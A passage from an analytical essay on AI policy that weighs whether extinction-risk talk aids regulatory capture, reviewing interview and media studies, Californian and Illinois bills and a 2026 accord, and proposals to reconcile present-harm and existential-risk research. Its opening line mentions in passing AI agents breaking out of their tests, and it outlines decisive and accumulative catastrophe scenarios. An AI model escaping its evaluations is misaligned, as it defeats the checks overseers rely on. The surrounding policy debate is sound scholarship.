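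The evidence is mostly against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, although little of it covers budgets and most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents broke out of their tests. Better data might not end the dispute, because funding figures can't settle how large the risk of extinction is. If a foundation did move a million dollars from work on bias to work on extinction, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would call that sensible, and someone who puts it near zero would call it a waste.

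### How companies influence the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say that regulatory capture requires a policy that goes against the public interest and that resulted from industry influence. By this standard, a law that companies helped to write isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

In the classic theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because new competitors can't afford to comply. People who accuse AI companies of stoking fear usually mean that the companies want strict rules for this reason. But a company can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do very little.

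The AI industry can easily capture its regulators, because the technology changes quickly, a few rich firms dominate the market, and those firms know far more about their products than any official does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who realise how little they know turn to the same firms for advice.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. None of them worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewers asked how companies were trying to influence policy, and the most common answers were:

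- *Agenda-setting* (15 interviews): steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others.
- *Advocacy* (13): lobbying, private meetings and dinners. Industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.
- *Academic capture* (10): paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities can't afford.
- *Information management* (9): withholding facts such as what a model's training data contains.
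- *Status* (7): using the prestige of famous executives and engineers.
- *Media capture* (7): sponsoring articles and events.

The prominence of agenda-setting may give the critics some support, since talk of extinction could be a way to set the agenda, but the interviewees mostly described other messages. Companies told officials that regulation would let China win, or that safety and innovation were in conflict. According to one interviewee, executives who opposed regulation played down the danger by saying that the people who really build AI aren't afraid of it.

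Most of the specialists feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense because training a model might cost a billion dollars, which already keeps small firms out. Most did not think American policy had been captured yet. These are the impressions of a small group not chosen at random, and they date from before most of the laws discussed below.

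Birhane and colleagues found a similar result in newspapers. They read 100 news articles about AI regulation, found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture, and listed the arguments people used to justify them. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. Fear of extinction is not among the 11 arguments on their list, although a quarter of the articles came from the months around the Bletchley Park summit, when the subject was widely discussed. Birhane is a strong critic of the industry, so she had no reason to leave it out. However, the two people who read each article initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. They may also have counted warnings that exaggerated AI's power under a separate category, "hyping technologies".

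### Three laws and an accord

California's SB 1047 of 2024 is a good test of whether companies use fear of catastrophe to get regulation. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over a disaster. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

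These companies fought SB 1047, which offered strict rules, so they probably weren't talking about catastrophe in order to get such rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. The paper argues against a central government regulator, so many examples of such lobbying would have helped its case. But SB 1047 is a weaker test of Stigler's theory because it applied only to very expensive models and so would have done little to hinder small competitors.

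In 2026 AI companies supported another Californian bill, SB 813. In its original version, a private body approved by the state could certify a developer's model, which would give the developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That protection gives companies a reason to prefer the bill to SB 1047. Supporters can answer that private specialists may understand AI better than civil servants do, and that a developer has to earn the certificate. Whether the bill is an example of regulatory capture depends on how hard the certificate is to earn.

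The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 commits them to even less. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. This fits Gebru's complaint that the executives want to police themselves. It also fits the fear among Wei's interviewees of weak regulation, rather than of a barrier against competitors.

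To show that fear of extinction helped the companies get this accord, a critic would also need evidence that they would otherwise have faced something stricter. That is doubtful, because the Trump administration opposed binding rules for AI anyway, and without the alarm of that summer the companies might not have had to sign anything.

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is harder to call a favour to the industry, because companies can't withdraw from a law as they can from a promise. Its effect depends on who the auditors are. One of Wei's interviewees said that AI auditors get invited to the same events as company staff. Wei and colleagues think this could lead auditors to share the companies' outlook, and compare the situation with finance before the 2008 crash.

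These cases suggest that AI companies, like most industries, want light regulation. They have talked about catastrophe while opposing a law meant to prevent one, which is a fair reason to distrust them. But this doesn't show that talking about catastrophe gets them light regulation, and arguments about China and innovation seem to do more to keep regulation light.

### Proposals to join the two camps

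Several philosophers think the people who study present harms and the people who fear extinction should stop treating each other as rivals. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommend separating the question of how serious a risk is from the question of who gains when people talk about it, which people often mix up. Musk may gain from talk of extinction, for example, but that is not evidence about the danger. Sætra and Danaher fear that if the quarrel continues, nobody will manage either kind of risk.

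Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that present harms might themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writers imagine a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI suddenly kills or overpowers everybody. Kasirzadeh describes an *accumulative* one:

1. AI causes many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.
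2. These harms interact, and gradually weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks, such as elections, markets and trust between people.
3. A moderate shock that a healthy society would have survived then sets off a chain of failures.
4. Civilisation collapses and can't recover.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made a more modest version of the argument, in which today's AI worsens other existential risks. For instance, a country full of disinformation might handle a pandemic badly.

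Kasirzadeh's account gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about the hospital software and the Memphis turbines. Its weak point is the step from damage to irreversible collapse. Societies repair damage, so harms accumulate only if they come faster than people can deal with them, and a collapse is existential only if no later generation can rebuild. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of its people or more. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to find the critical thresholds, but without at least a rough idea of where they lie, nobody can say how large this risk is.

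Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose, more practically, treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. They think tying AI safety to extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of the field, and makes people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. Two engineers can work on the same fault even if one thinks it could eventually kill everyone and the other thinks it will only inconvenience customers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still want research on existential risk to continue as one part of the field.

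### Why critics refuse

Bender rejected the idea of a reconciliation between AI safety researchers and people who study discrimination and surveillance in a 2023 essay titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. In her view there was no schism because the two groups had never been united. People studying discrimination and surveillance had their own methods and literature long before AI safety became fashionable, and they don't see what they would gain from a merger.

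Critics who think nobody should build general-purpose AI systems, as Gebru does, also have reason to think that joining the field of AI safety would work against their aims, because much of its research helps companies sell such systems. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list of influential safety research includes the method of using human feedback to make language models follow instructions, which OpenAI used to turn its models into ChatGPT.

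Kasirzadeh's argument may not appeal to them either, because it makes present harms important for the wrong reason. A sick woman who misses out on care because of a faulty program has suffered an injustice even if civilisation is in no danger. If her case matters mainly as a step towards collapse, harms that don't contribute to collapse, or that fall on people with little influence over the world's institutions, would get lower priority. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of poorer countries, quoting a criticism of wealthy people for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

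These are good reasons for critics to keep their own field, but not to refuse to support the same law. Auditors can check both whether a model rejects disabled job applicants and whether it would help someone attack a power station. The two camps would still have to agree on how to divide the auditors' time.
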